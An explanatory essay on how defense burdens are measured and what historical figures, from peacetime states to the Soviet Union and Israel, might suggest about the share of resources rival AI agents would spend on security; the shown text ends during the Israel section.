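# Historical defense burdens and what they suggest about security spending by AI agents

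## What a defense burden measures and why it might inform forecasts about AI

A country's defense burden is the share of its output that it spends on its military in a year. The world's burden was 2.5 percent in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), whose database of military budgets goes back to 1949. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, puts Germany's burden in 1943 at 70 percent.

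These figures may help us forecast how much advanced AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals on their own over long periods, would spend on protecting themselves from one another. Suppose that several such agents come to control large resources and have incompatible goals. Whatever they spend on security is unavailable for anything else that they, or the people they act for, might want. Losing 2 percent of their resources this way would be a nuisance, while losing 70 percent would leave less than a third for everything else. Nobody has observed such agents coexisting, but states have been in a situation that appears broadly similar, and they have left records of their spending.

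### What goes into the ratio

The denominator is usually gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year minus the goods and services that producers use up. A bakery that buys flour for $40 and sells the bread for $100 adds $60 to GDP. An army sells nothing, so national accountants value its work at what it costs, including wages. Kaitila and Määttänen (2021) explain this in *Asevelvollisuuden kustannukset*, a study of what conscription costs Finland. Older figures sometimes use a measure similar to GDP. For the Second World War, Harrison divides by gross national product for the United States and by net national expenditure for Britain. The difference can shift a wartime burden by some percentage points but will not turn a high burden into a low one.

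The numerator is military expenditure, which has no agreed definition worldwide. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* includes spending on the armed forces, defense ministries, military space programs and any paramilitary forces trained and equipped for military operations. This covers soldiers' pay and pensions, fuel and repairs, weapons, research, bases and military aid, which counts toward the donor's total. It excludes veterans' benefits, civil defense and the cost of demobilizing troops or destroying old weapons. Including pensions is open to dispute, since they add no fighting power today, but SIPRI argues that no state could maintain a working army without them. In nearly every country, most military expenditure goes to people and running costs, although journalists often call the total "arms spending".

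The list excludes ordinary police, private guards and the computer security that firms buy. That gap may matter for a comparison with AI agents, because an agent that runs on computers would presumably put much of its defense effort into computer security.

SIPRI calculates the burden by dividing a year's military expenditure by the same year's GDP, both in local currency. This avoids the exchange-rate problems of comparisons in dollars, but governments still differ in what they report, and SIPRI considers its data better suited to following one country over time than to close comparison between two. The ratio also measures spending rather than military capability. A state with a low burden may be relying on weapons it bought earlier. Russian military spending plummeted after the Soviet collapse in 1991, for example, but Russia still had the Soviet nuclear arsenal and much of the conventional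 stock.

Military spending is commonly measured in absolute terms, as a share of output (the defense burden), or as a share of government spending, and these measures can rank the same two countries in opposite orders. In 2025 the United States spent $954 billion on its military, nearly 38 times Algeria's $25.4 billion. The absolute amount is what matters to a rival. But Algeria spent 8.8 percent of its output, compared with 3.1 percent for the United States, so it gave up far more of what it had. The military also took 25 percent of Algerian government spending, against a world average of 6.9 percent. This share shows what the military displaces within the state's budget, but it depends on how large that budget is. Algeria's two percentages imply that its government spends about 35 percent of GDP. A government half that size relative to GDP, with the same defense burden, would spend half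 its budget on the military.

Share of output is the natural measure for AI agents, because they would have no separate government budget and the question is what portion of their resources they would spend on security. Absolute spending still matters a lot for who wins. Harrison writes of Italy and Japan, whose economies were much smaller than those of their British and American enemies: "Even a high percentage of a small quantity was still a small quantity."

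### Four ways the ratio misleads

Defense budgets understate the cost of a conscript army because they count only what the state pays draftees, which is less than they could earn elsewhere. Poutvaara and Wagener (2007), in *Conscription*, treat the draft as a tax in the form of labor and define its real cost as the pay each draftee would have needed to join voluntarily. They cite an estimate that Belgium's former draft cost twice what the budget showed.

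Kaitila and Määttänen estimate the value of conscript labor missing from Finland's defense budget in 2017. About 22,000 people a year served for an average of 272 days, which comes to some 16,500 person-years. At the average man's gross pay plus employers' contributions, that labor was worth about €923 million. Conscripts received a little over €40 million in daily allowances, which leaves roughly €880 million, or 0.4 percent of GDP, outside the budget. (The true cost is lower if service teaches recruits things that raise their later pay.) SIPRI gives Finland a burden of 1.4 percent for 2016, so including the missing amount would raise it by more than a quarter. Underpaying conscripts also lowers measured GDP, because national accounts value an army at cost, but adding 0.4 percent of GDP to both military spending and GDP still gives a burden of about 1.8 percent.

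A draft can even raise the total cost to the economy while lowering the cost that appears in the budget. The ifo Institute's *Economic Costs of Reintroducing Conscription or a Compulsory Social Year* (2024) estimates that drafting a quarter of each cohort in Germany would cut private consumption by €20 billion, while hiring the same labor at market pay would cut it by €14 billion. The draft does more harm partly because a year of compulsory service distorts people's later choices about education and work. Paid volunteers may lose this advantage in a very large army, because the taxes that finance them also harm the economy. Kaitila and Määttänen report a 1992 calculation by Lee and McKenzie in which a draft becomes less costly once the army needs about 55 percent of the eligible population, a level that a country would approach only in a war for survival.

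Other costs are recorded, but outside the defense ministry's accounts. SIPRI gives examples from the years up to 2015. Russia paid for some military research out of its science budget, Chile bought weapons abroad with a tenth of the annual revenue of its state copper company, and the Indonesian military ran businesses. SIPRI adds such items where it can find them, which brings China's total to about 1.4 times its official defense budget. Secrecy is a separate problem. Russia classified around 79 percent of its National Defence budget in 2025, so outsiders know the total but little about what it buys. Where a government releases nothing, SIPRI publishes no figure. It has had none for Eritrea since 2003 or North Korea since 2018, so the published range may well omit some of the most militarized countries. The Soviet Union's burden is also known only from estimates. Hidden spending nearly always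 makes a burden look too low.

The defense burden can change with the prices used to calculate it, even when every quantity is known. Suppose a country makes 90 loaves and 10 shells in peacetime, all at $1 apiece, so its burden is 10 percent. In wartime it makes 50 loaves and 50 shells, which would be a burden of 50 percent at peacetime prices. But mass production has cut the price of a shell to 50 cents, and scarcity has raised the price of a loaf to $2. At these wartime prices, the shells are worth $25 and the loaves $100, so the burden is 20 percent.

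Both answers are valid, but they measure different things. The burden at constant prices shows how far the volume of production has shifted from peacetime, while the burden at current prices also reflects how scarce each kind of good has become. Harrison finds constant prices more useful for comparing war efforts. The choice makes little or no difference for the United States and Germany, but it makes a large one for the Soviet Union. Weapons there became cheaper and food more expensive, as in the invented country, so the burden at current prices fell far below the burden at prewar prices. Harrison has no constant-price figures for Japan or Italy, so their current-price figures could be off in either direction.

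A burden can also rise because output falls. On Harrison's figures, Soviet GDP fell from $359 billion in 1941 to $274 billion in 1942, in 1990 prices, under the German invasion. Had military spending stayed the same, the burden would still have risen from 28 percent to about 37 percent. It actually reached 61 percent. Multiplying each burden by that year's GDP shows that real military spending grew by about two thirds, while the burden more than doubled.

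### Guns, butter and the missing enforcer

Economists describe the choice behind these figures as one between guns and butter. Guns are whatever an actor uses to fight, defend or deter, and butter is what it produces to consume. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) credits Trygve Haavelmo with the first economic model of this choice, in 1954. In this branch of economics, people produce and trade as they do in the rest of the field, but they can also seize what others have produced and have to guard their own output.

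A weapon is useful only in relation to the weapons on the other side, whereas a baker's second oven makes more bread whatever the neighbors do. If two rivals both double their arsenals, each has less to spend on other things, and neither is necessarily safer. This can happen without a war, since arms can also deter attack or provide backing in a negotiation. The defense burden is then what the parties spend to maintain a peace that depends on their being armed.

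States bear this burden because they live in anarchy, in the sense that no authority above them enforces their agreements. A firm can go to court if its partner breaks a contract, but a state whose rival cheats on a disarmament treaty can rely only on its own strength and that of its allies. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that parties under anarchy cannot write enforceable contracts that would eliminate arming, because enforcement itself depends on a credible threat of force.

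A model built on these ideas could in principle predict the burden of AI agents directly. It would have to include how strongly an advantage in guns affects who wins, and in 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of that relationship, even for human conflicts. This makes it appealing to estimate the burden from the historical record of states instead, without modeling the mechanism.

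### From states to AI agents

The shortcut is a calibration argument, which uses a quantity observed in one setting to set expectations for another. It has three premises and a conclusion drawn from them.

1. States are actors with no enforcer above them.
2. The share of output that a state spends on its military reflects a reasoned trade-off between guns and butter.
3. AI agents with conflicting goals would face a similar trade-off.
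4. So the share of their resources that AI agents spend on security would fall in or near the range that states have shown.

Premise 1 requires more than the absence of a world government, because alliances, treaties and the protection of a stronger power might provide some of the enforcement that a world government would. If they do, low peacetime defense burdens partly reflect that enforcement and are a poor guide to spending in a world without it. The premise holds to the extent that states arm as though nobody else would reliably come to their aid.

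Premise 2 holds only if governments weigh security against its cost with some care. They can make mistakes, but not consistently in one direction, as they would if generals or arms makers regularly got more than security required. Rivals must also be the main reason for the spending, and often they are not. Nigeria, for example, raised its military budget by 55 percent in 2025 amid insurgency at home. Finally, the published figures must track real costs closely enough that underpaying soldiers or hiding spending in a secret fund is not mistaken for restraint.

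Premise 3 is the most demanding. It requires that the agents have something rivals could take or destroy, and that no common overseer, human or otherwise, would stop those rivals. Security must also compete with the agents' other aims, so that computers used for defense are unavailable for other work. The trade-off must then resemble the one states face in size as well as in kind. How much a state spends on defense depends on how much of its wealth an enemy could seize, how much a lead in arms helps in a fight, how much output its population needs to survive, and whether the two sides can trust a deal. AI agents might differ from states in all of these respects. Their defense burden would also be hard to measure, because someone would have to decide what counts as the yearly output of an agent whose income is computing time and electricity, and which of its activities count as defense. For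 example, a software fix that makes a system both faster and harder to break into serves both defense and other aims.

Premise 4 follows from the others only if the circumstances of AI agents fall within or close to the range that states have experienced, and if a small change in circumstances produces only a small change in the defense burden. Even then, a range of burdens from about 1 percent to about 75 percent excludes very little. The argument gives a useful forecast only if we can also identify which states, and in which years, AI agents would most resemble.

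## Peacetime states: a few percent of output

Most states spend near the bottom of the 1 to 75 percent range. Of the 40 countries with the largest military budgets in 2025, 33 spent 3.3 percent of GDP or less, according to SIPRI. The United States spent 3.1 percent, Britain 2.4, Germany and India 2.3, France 2.0, China an estimated 1.7 and Japan 1.4. Mexico and Switzerland spent less than 1 percent. Of the seven countries that spent more than 3.3 percent, Ukraine is fighting for its survival. The other six, Poland, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Israel and Algeria, spent between 4.5 and 8.8 percent.

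The world's burden of 2.5 percent is total military spending divided by total output, so large economies weigh heavily in it. The United States accounts for a third of the spending, and without it the figure would be about 2.3 percent. SIPRI also averages the burdens of the states in each region, counting small countries as much as large ones. In 2025 this average was 3.8 percent in the Middle East, 3.2 in Europe (where Ukraine raises it considerably), 1.8 in Africa, 1.6 in Asia and Oceania, and 1.2 in the Americas.

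Burdens usually change slowly. In 2025, the burden changed by a percentage point or more in only six countries, including Ukraine, where it rose by 5.6 points. A country can also build up its military rapidly while its burden stays steady. China has raised its military spending for 31 years in a row, and by 62 percent in real terms between 2016 and 2025. Its burden in 2025 still equaled its average over the previous nine years, because its economy grew about as fast as its military budget.

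A dangerous neighbor does not always lead to a high burden. India and Pakistan fought a short conflict in May 2025, and India revised the Air Force's operating and personnel costs upward by 18 percent from the original budget. Yet India's burden that year was 2.3 percent and Pakistan's was 2.9 percent. South Korea, which faces a nuclear-armed North Korea, spent 2.6 percent. Taiwan spent 2.1 percent while Chinese forces held increasingly complex drills around the island, though Taiwan's government now aims for 5 percent by 2030. Some of these states expect help from a powerful ally, so their own budgets may understate what their security costs.

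### NATO's pledge of 5 percent

The clearest sign that peacetime burdens may rise is the spending targets of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), an alliance of 32 countries that accounts for 55 percent of world military spending. In 2014 its members set a target of 2 percent of GDP by 2024. In June 2025 they agreed to reach 5 percent by 2035, with at least 3.5 percentage points going to core military spending. The other 1.5 can go to what NATO calls "defence- and security-related spending", which could include protecting critical infrastructure, preparing civilians for emergencies and strengthening the arms industry. Only the core part resembles a defense burden as SIPRI measures it.

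By SIPRI's figures, 23 members spent at least 2 percent in 2025, but only Poland, at 4.5 percent, and Latvia, at 3.6 percent, spent more than 3.5 percent. Germany has pledged to reach 3.5 percent by 2029. Britain spent 2.4 percent and aims to reach 3 percent in the early 2030s. It has been cutting its foreign aid budget to pay for the increase.

NATO estimates published when its leaders met in Ankara in July 2026 show core spending by Canada and the European members rising 11 percent, from $571 billion in 2025 to $634 billion in 2026, according to Kurdistan24's *NATO Reports 11% Rise in European Defense Spending as Trump Presses Allies* (2026). Five members, including Poland and the Baltic countries, have met the 5 percent target, while Slovenia has the lowest core spending, at 1.61 percent. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, put the alliance's total defense and security spending at "around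 4%" of GDP, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO doubles down on defence goals with €70b Ukraine pledge, new spending* (2026). That figure includes the related spending as well as core spending, so it isn't comparable to SIPRI's 2.5 percent for the world.

NATO's figures are also hard to check. Kurdistan24 reports that core spending by Europe and Canada rose about 19 percent between 2024 and 2025, which would be roughly $91 billion. *NATO reaffirms alliance unity, collective defense in Ankara declaration* (Donmez, 2026) reports that the leaders' declaration put the increase at more than $139 billion. The two numbers may use different prices or exchange rates. SIPRI complains that NATO does not publish the detail behind its calculations. For example, NATO's estimate of Canada's spending in 2025 was $5 billion higher than SIPRI's, or about 0.2 percent of Canadian GDP, and NATO did not disclose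 what the extra money covered.

The related spending is defined even more loosely, because NATO has given its members little guidance on what qualifies. In 2025 Italy reportedly tried to include the cost of a bridge to Sicily. SIPRI warns that such targets encourage governments to relabel civilian projects as military ones. If they do, the published share of output could rise by a percentage point or more without members spending more on their armed forces.

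### From the Cold War back to 1870

A core burden of 3.5 percent would still be modest by Cold War standards. The United States spent roughly 9 percent of GDP on defense in the early 1960s and 6 percent in the mid-1980s, but only about 3 percent by 2000. Growth in output explains only part of the drop after 1990. World military spending also fell in real terms after the Soviet collapse, according to SIPRI figures cited in Conversable Economist's *snapshots of global defense spending* (2026). In 2025, Germany's burden exceeded 2 percent for the first time since 1990.

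Peacetime covers very different levels of danger, which matters for the calibration argument. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly during the Cold War, yet for decades the United States kept its burden at two or three times its present level. An older Our World in Data page describes Britain's peacetime burden as fluctuating around 2.5 percent, which is close to today's figure, but Britain spent more than 5 percent through the 1950s and most of the 1960s.

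The economic historian Jari Eloranta takes a longer view in the University of Helsinki's *Military spending accounts for an ever smaller proportion of the world economy*. The title's claim holds for the decades since the height of the Cold War but not for the most recent one, when the world's burden rose from 2.2 percent of output in 2016 to 2.5 percent in 2025, its highest level since 2009.

Before the First World War, defense burdens were similar to today's. Reconstructions of national income suggest that most of the great powers spent between 2 and 5 percent of output on defense from 1870 to 1913, and the United States about 1 percent or less. These states were openly preparing for war with one another, and most had large conscript armies whose budgets understated their cost.

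Eloranta (2007), in *From the great illusion to the Great War*, studied what drove military spending in sixteen countries over this period. He found that governments responded rationally to threats from likely enemies and to the arms of potential allies, often looking beyond their formal alliances. This supports the calibration argument's second premise, that governments weigh military against civilian spending with some care. But he also found that low spending by Britain and the United States encouraged other states to spend more. One country's burden therefore depends partly on how much others are willing to spend, and restraint by the strongest countries does not necessarily lower total spending.

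The main Western democracies cut their forces after 1918, and for most of the 1920s their defense burdens were in the low single digits as a percentage of output. They rearmed in the second half of the 1930s. Scholars have tried less often to explain military competition in the interwar period as a whole than in the Cold War or the years before 1914, according to *Demand for Military Spending Between the Wars* (2017).

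All these older figures are less secure than SIPRI's recent ones because records are missing, currencies changed, and governments defined their military budgets in different ways. *Measuring Arms* (Barnum, Fariss and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Global Military Spending Dataset, which combines many existing series with some new ones. It uses a latent variable model, a statistical method that treats each source's figure as an imperfect measurement of a true amount nobody observed. The model's estimate is fairly precise where several sources agree, and has a wider range of plausible values where they conflict or have gaps. Burdens calculated from these estimates carry the same uncertainty. Reporting it is more honest than giving a single number, but it doesn't make up for the missing records.

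### Large shares of small budgets

In the three centuries or so before 1800, early modern governments did little besides fight wars, prepare for them and repay the money they had borrowed for earlier ones. The military often took most of the budget, but the budget was a small part of the economy. The defense burden is the military's share of government spending multiplied by government spending as a share of output. A king who spent 80 percent of his budget on soldiers, when that budget was 5 percent of output, had a burden of 4 percent. A modern government that spends 40 percent of GDP and gives the military 6 percent of its budget has a burden of 2.4 percent. The two burdens differ by less than two percentage points, even though the king spent a far larger share of his budget on the military.

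Early modern budgets were small because rulers had trouble collecting more. Most people farmed and ate much of what they grew, and officials had no reliable way to find out what anyone earned. Treasury accounts also left out military costs that others bore directly. Towns paid for their own walls, households had to feed and lodge soldiers, and nobles sometimes equipped troops themselves. The true burden was therefore higher than the accounts suggest, perhaps much higher, for the same reason that a modern budget understates the cost of conscripts.

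Eighteenth-century Britain was unusually good at raising money, and taxes took roughly a tenth of national income for much of the century. In peacetime, close to half of government spending went to interest on debt, most of it from past wars, and perhaps two fifths went to the army and navy. That implies a peacetime burden of around 4 percent of national income. Including the interest would about double it, but SIPRI's definition excludes payments for past military activities, which would rule the interest out. Britain borrowed heavily and spent much more during its frequent wars, so a peacetime figure captures only part of what its rivalry with France cost over the century.

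Even an accurately measured defense burden can understate a poor country's sacrifice. Part of any economy's output, the subsistence floor, has to keep people alive, and a government cannot spend it on the military without destroying the workforce that supports the army. According to a description reproduced by Our World in Data, the Global Military Spending Dataset sets this floor at $3 per person per day, or $2 in calculations meant for earlier periods, and divides military spending by the surplus above it. Suppose average income is $4 a day and the military takes 3 percent of it, or 12 cents. With a floor of $3, the surplus is only $1, so the military takes 12 percent of it. Where average income is $100 a day, the same 3 percent of output is only 3.1 percent of the surplus.

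The researchers find that poor states' burdens are much higher on this measure than on the usual one. An early modern burden of 4 percent may therefore have been close to the most the economy could sustain for long, while the United States chooses to spend only 3.1 percent and could spend many times more if it had to.

### From soldiers to equipment

For states without usable accounts, historians can start from the number of soldiers. The defense burden equals the armed forces' share of the workforce multiplied by the ratio of military spending per soldier to output per worker. If soldiers are 2 percent of all workers and the state spends as much on each as an average worker produces, the burden is 2 percent.

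Historians commonly put the army of the early Roman Empire at around 300,000 men, in a population of 50 to 60 million. If two fifths of the population worked, soldiers made up between 1.2 and 1.5 percent of the workforce. Nobody knows exactly what each soldier cost in pay, food, equipment and fortifications. If each cost twice what an average worker produced, the burden would have been between 2.5 and 3 percent of output, and at three times it would have been about 4 percent. This is a rough calculation, but for the burden to reach 10 percent, each soldier would have had to cost roughly seven to eight times what an average worker produced.

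In the United States today, about 1.3 million people serve on active duty in a labor force of roughly 170 million, or a little under 0.8 percent. But the defense burden is 3.1 percent of output, because the country spends over $700,000 a year for each of them, about four times its output per worker. The money also pays for reservists, civilian staff, submarines, satellites and research. If a poor country with a mass army conscripts 4 percent of its workers and spends only half of an average worker's output on each, its burden is 2 percent. That country is five times as militarized as the United States by share of workers in uniform, but less militarized by share of output.

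Troop numbers and military spending have also diverged over time. Armed forces shrank from an average of 638 people per 100,000 inhabitants in 2008 to 518 in 2026, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026), an annual ranking of countries by how peaceful they are. From 2008 to 2025, the institute's measure of the cost of the world's militaries rose by 66 percent after inflation. The institute attributes the fall in numbers to technological warfare. Pay and running costs, not weapons purchases, still make up most military spending. Complex equipment adds to these costs because it needs fuel, spare parts and technicians who could earn good money elsewhere.

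### Police, guards and supervisors

A defense burden leaves out most of what a society spends on protection from its own members. One way to gauge that spending is to count the people who do the work. In May 2021, nearly 3.4 million people in the United States, or 2.4 percent of those employed, worked in protective service jobs (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Over 60 percent of protective service jobs were in the public sector*, 2022). About 1.1 million of them were security guards, 665,000 were police and sheriff's patrol officers, and 393,000 worked in prisons and jails. Excluding the 317,000 firefighters in the total, whose job is not to protect people from each other, the share was about 2.2 percent.

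*Guard Labor* (Bowles and Jayadev, 2004) makes a much broader count, of the people an economy uses to enforce claims and protect property instead of producing things. The count includes soldiers, civilian defense staff, arms workers, police, court and prison employees and private guards. Less obviously, it also includes supervisors, prisoners and the unemployed.

The model describes a workplace in which an employer can't specify in a contract how hard someone must work. The employer sets a wage and pays supervisors to watch. The worker weighs the unpleasantness of a little more effort against its benefit, which is the reduction in the chance of being fired multiplied by how much worse off the worker would be without the job. More supervision makes slacking riskier, and higher unemployment makes dismissal more painful, so both increase effort. In the model, the threat of joining the unemployed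 keeps others working, much as the threat of joining prisoners deters crime.

Supervisors are the hardest group to count because many also do productive work, such as solving technical problems. Bowles and Jayadev used a government dictionary of occupations to identify jobs that mainly involve supervising people, and arrived at 11.7 percent of the American labor force in 1979. They compared this with a 1980 survey, in which 10.6 percent of the labor force both directed other people's tasks and had a say over their pay, promotion or dismissal. But 19.7 percent directed other people's tasks in some way, so a looser definition would have produced a much larger number.

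In 2002 guard labor made up roughly one in five employees, not counting the unemployed and prisoners. Most of them were supervisors, who made up 15.7 percent of the labor force. People who guard people, property or borders made up only about 4 percent. The military part of guard labor, which includes arms workers and civilian defense staff, had fallen from 5.4 percent in 1966 to 1.5 percent. Among police, prison staff and private guards, the share employed privately rose from 28 percent in 1890 to 47 percent in 2002.

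The broad figure is a poor match for a defense burden because it includes supervisors who keep warehouse staff working, which does not protect the company from an attack by a rival. The result also depends heavily on definitions. Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, define guard labor as occupations devoted to extracting effort from workers, and find that it grew from 19.5 percent of the labor force in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017.

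Counts of jobs also miss informal guarding, which complicates comparisons between countries. Bowles and Jayadev estimate that guard labor, excluding police and private guards, ranges from about a tenth of the labor force in Switzerland to over a fifth in the United States and Britain. The share is higher where incomes are more unequal, though they caution that this does not establish a cause. They also suggest that Swiss people may do more of the guarding informally, for example by calling a neighbor whose party keeps them awake, when an American might call the police.

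A narrower count, which leaves out supervisors, prisoners and the unemployed, is more useful for this comparison. In a 2014 newspaper article reposted by American Vision Magazine (2014), Bowles and Jayadev used it to count 5.2 million American guard workers in 2011, about 3.4 percent of the labor force, including the military. As with soldiers, the share of workers need not equal the share of output, because a night watchman costs much less than a missile engineer and her equipment.

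### The economic impact of violence

The Institute for Economics & Peace counts money instead of jobs and covers the whole world. It estimates that violence had an economic impact of $21.8 trillion in 2025, or 10.5 percent of world GDP, at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. Less than half of that total is spending of any kind, so the world's defense burden is well below 10.5 percent.

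The institute adds direct costs, indirect costs and a multiplier. Direct costs include military budgets, policing and medical treatment for victims. Indirect costs are later losses, such as the income a murdered person would have earned. The multiplier represents the extra economic activity the money would have generated in more productive uses. The institute assumes that each dollar of direct cost displaces one further dollar of activity, so it counts every direct cost twice. The table below regroups the institute's figures and expresses each as a share of the world GDP implied by the institute's headline percentage.

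| Part of the estimate for 2025 | Trillions of dollars | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 4.7 | 2.3% |
| Police, courts and other internal security | 3.2 | 1.5% |
| Private security | 0.8 | 0.4% |
| Other direct costs | 0.7 | 0.3% |
| Indirect losses | 3.1 | 1.5% |
| Multiplier | 9.3 | 4.5% |
| Total | 21.8 | 10.5% |

The multiplier is the largest single item, and it is an assumption about a world without violence, not recorded spending. The indirect losses measure harm that protection failed to prevent, and they include $774 billion attributed to suicide, which is unrelated to defense against others. The first three rows come closest to what an actor spends on security and total about 4.2 percent of world GDP. Even these are approximate, because courts also settle divorces and contract disputes, and estimates of military spending differ. The institute puts Ukraine's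 at 21 percent of GDP, while SIPRI puts it at 40 percent.

Changes between editions can also mislead. The previous year's estimate, in Vision of Humanity's *What is the economic impact of violence in 2025*, was $19.97 trillion for 2024, or 11.6 percent of GDP. The new edition has a higher total but a lower percentage, 10.5. The measure of output must have changed, because the two editions imply values of world GDP about a fifth apart, far more than one year's growth. The lower percentage is therefore weak evidence that the world economy outgrew violence.

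Whether a forecast for AI agents should include police spending depends on whether the agents would have a common enforcer. States fund armies because they lack one, whereas police and courts are part of the cost of having one. Agents without an enforcer would have no police to fund, but each might have to do for itself what police do for a citizen. If so, the military burden alone would be too low a starting point, and 4.2 percent would be closer.

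These figures also leave out most spending on computer security. Market estimates put worldwide spending on security products and services at around $200 billion a year, or a little under 0.2 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates. These estimates generally exclude much of the time that companies' own staff spend on security, and they exclude the cost of working more slowly for safety's sake, such as when a company keeps a system off the internet or makes two people approve each change. Firms can keep their security bills this low partly because police, courts and governments also pursue attackers.

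## Garrison states: high burdens held for years

Some states have spent several times the usual peacetime share of output on their militaries for many years without fighting a total war, one that absorbs most of what an economy can spare. They can be called garrison states, though Harold Lasswell, who made the phrase famous, meant something different by it. If AI agents had sharply conflicting goals and little trust in one another, they might resemble these states more than they would resemble Mexico or Switzerland.

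### Rule by soldiers

The political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941), in *The Garrison State*, imagined a society in which "specialists on violence", meaning soldiers, had replaced businessmen as the most powerful group. He thought air raids would endanger civilians as much as troops, so the rulers would have to run the whole country as one military enterprise. Everyone would have a duty to work. Plebiscites would replace elections, independent associations would disappear, and officers would need to be skilled managers and propagandists. Lasswell offered this as a possibility for researchers to prepare for, and knew of no country with modern technology that already fit the description.

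Lasswell's definition concerns who rules, so it doesn't imply any particular defense burden. In the fiscal sense, a garrison state is any state that keeps its burden far above the peacetime norm for many years. The Soviet Union fits the fiscal sense but not Lasswell's. Even low independent estimates put its burden at more than twice that of most states today, but Communist Party officials made the important decisions and controlled the generals. Lasswell treated rule by party officials as a transitional form, not yet a garrison state.

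His one prediction about spending was that the rulers would hold back civilian goods and use war scares to keep people willing to go without them. A burden that grew this way would reflect the rulers' interest in staying in power as much as any threat from abroad.

### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union faced the United States and its NATO allies and, from the 1960s, a hostile China. According to the CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects*, a secret assessment from the late 1970s, Soviet defense spending stayed between 11 and 13 percent of output from 1967 to 1977. The armed forces drafted 65 to 75 percent of the men who reached draft age, but soldiers and the defense ministry's civilian staff made up only 3 to 4 percent of the labor force. The military used less than 5 percent of the country's refined fuel. The burden was much heavier on the machinery industry, where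 weapons and other military equipment made up about a third of final output.

*How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison, 2003) explains how the Soviet state financed its defense spending. The budget set military spending and investment, and households could consume only what was left. The armed forces also paid conscripts far less than civilian workers earned and relied on the penalties for desertion to keep them.

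Outsiders could learn little from the published Soviet defense budget. In the 1970s it stayed between 17 and 18 billion rubles a year, because officials had moved weapons purchases and military research into a budget line for developing the national economy. The CIA instead used a building-block method. Analysts used intelligence to estimate how many tanks, aircraft, soldiers and other items the Soviet military bought or maintained each year, multiplied each quantity by a price, and added up the results. They used ruble prices where they knew them and otherwise converted dollar prices to rubles.

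With this method, an error in prices distorts the total even if the count is correct. If analysts correctly count 2,000 new tanks but price them at 100,000 rubles each when they really cost 200,000, the estimate will be 200 million rubles instead of 400 million. In 1976, the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the Soviet burden, from 6–8 percent of output to 11–13 percent, mostly because it adopted higher ruble prices for Soviet weapons. The higher prices meant that the arms industry was less efficient than analysts had assumed.

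The reason for the timing is disputed. Harrison reports that a figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970, more than twice the CIA's existing estimate, had reached the West. The agency maintained that it was already revising its prices and would have reached the higher estimate anyway.

The earlier estimate had also produced what the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* calls the "GNP paradox". The Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one and supported military programs at least as large, yet the two countries seemed to devote similar shares of output to defense. At common prices, the Soviet share should have been at least double the American one. The 1976 revision showed that Soviet weapons were not nearly as cheap in rubles, relative to other goods, as analysts had believed, so low ruble prices could explain less of the difference. The choice of currency did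 affect the measured burden, which the CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* puts at about 8 percent in ruble prices and 11 percent in dollar prices.

William Lee, a former CIA employee, started from the total output of the Soviet machinery industry, subtracted everything that went to civilian users, and attributed the remainder to the military. With this method, small errors in two large numbers can produce a large error in the difference between them. If the industry produces 100 units and civilians take 70, the remainder is 30, but an error of up to 3 units in each number means it could be anywhere from 24 to 36. Dmitri Steinberg tried to reconstruct the hidden flows in the Soviet national accounts. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and SIPRI added parts of other budget lines to the official defense figure. Harrison compares the results for 1980.

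| Estimate for 1980 | Share of output |
|---|---|
| DIA, high | 17.3% |
| Lee, high | 17.1% |
| DIA, low | 15.5% |
| CIA | 15.2% |
| Lee, low | 15.0% |
| Steinberg | 13.1% |
| Soviet budget as restated in 1989 | 7.9% |
| SIPRI at the time | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 2.8% |

Harrison calls the published budget a lie, and Soviet leaders eventually abandoned it. In March 1989 the defense minister still put the burden at 3 percent, but in May Mikhail Gorbachev admitted it was 9 percent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*. That month the Committee on the Present Danger, an American group that favored a stronger military, put the burden between 23 and 25 percent.

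Later evidence suggests a figure between Gorbachev's and the committee's. Harrison cites two former Soviet officials, one of whom had run the state planning agency. They wrote in 1999 that adding items missing from the 1989 defense budget would raise that year's burden from 8.6 to 10 percent. Steinberg questioned statisticians and former defense managers in Moscow in 1990 and 1991, and arrived at a total of at most 133 billion rubles for 1989, or about 14 percent of output. Scholars writing for SIPRI had estimated 10 to 15 percent a few years earlier, according to the newspaper article *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*. Harrison also examines a document dated January 1981 that implies much higher spending than earlier estimates, but he is not sure it is genuine. Most of the other evidence fits a burden of 10 to 15 percent in the 1980s.

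The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported that the CIA and DIA estimated the Soviet defense burden had risen from 12–14 percent in the early 1970s to 15–17 percent in the early 1980s. Military spending had been growing more slowly since 1974, but the economy was growing even more slowly, so the burden rose.

It is less clear that foreign threats explain so high a burden. Becker (1981), in *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, doubted that they do, and attributed the buildup to the leaders' priorities and a decision-making apparatus that kept them in place. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, later suggested that weapons purchases had leveled off because Soviet leaders may have considered the threat manageable. If Gates was right, the leaders did respond to danger, but Becker could also be right, because an apparatus that favored the military could have kept spending too high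 even as the leaders adjusted its growth. In that case, the Soviet burden overstates what a careful government in the same position would have spent.

### Israel

Israel has fought its neighbors repeatedly since 1948. Its defense burden is far better documented than the Soviet Union's. The burden was already high after the 1967 war, reached roughly 30 percent of output in the mid-1970s, after Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, and was still around 20 percent in the early 1980s.

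Israelis bore only part of this burden themselves. Much of the money bought weapons abroad, and the United States financed a large part of those purchases with grants and loans. The grants moved the cost to American taxpayers, and the loans postponed it. The Israeli government also ran large deficits, and inflation passed 400 percent a year in 1984.

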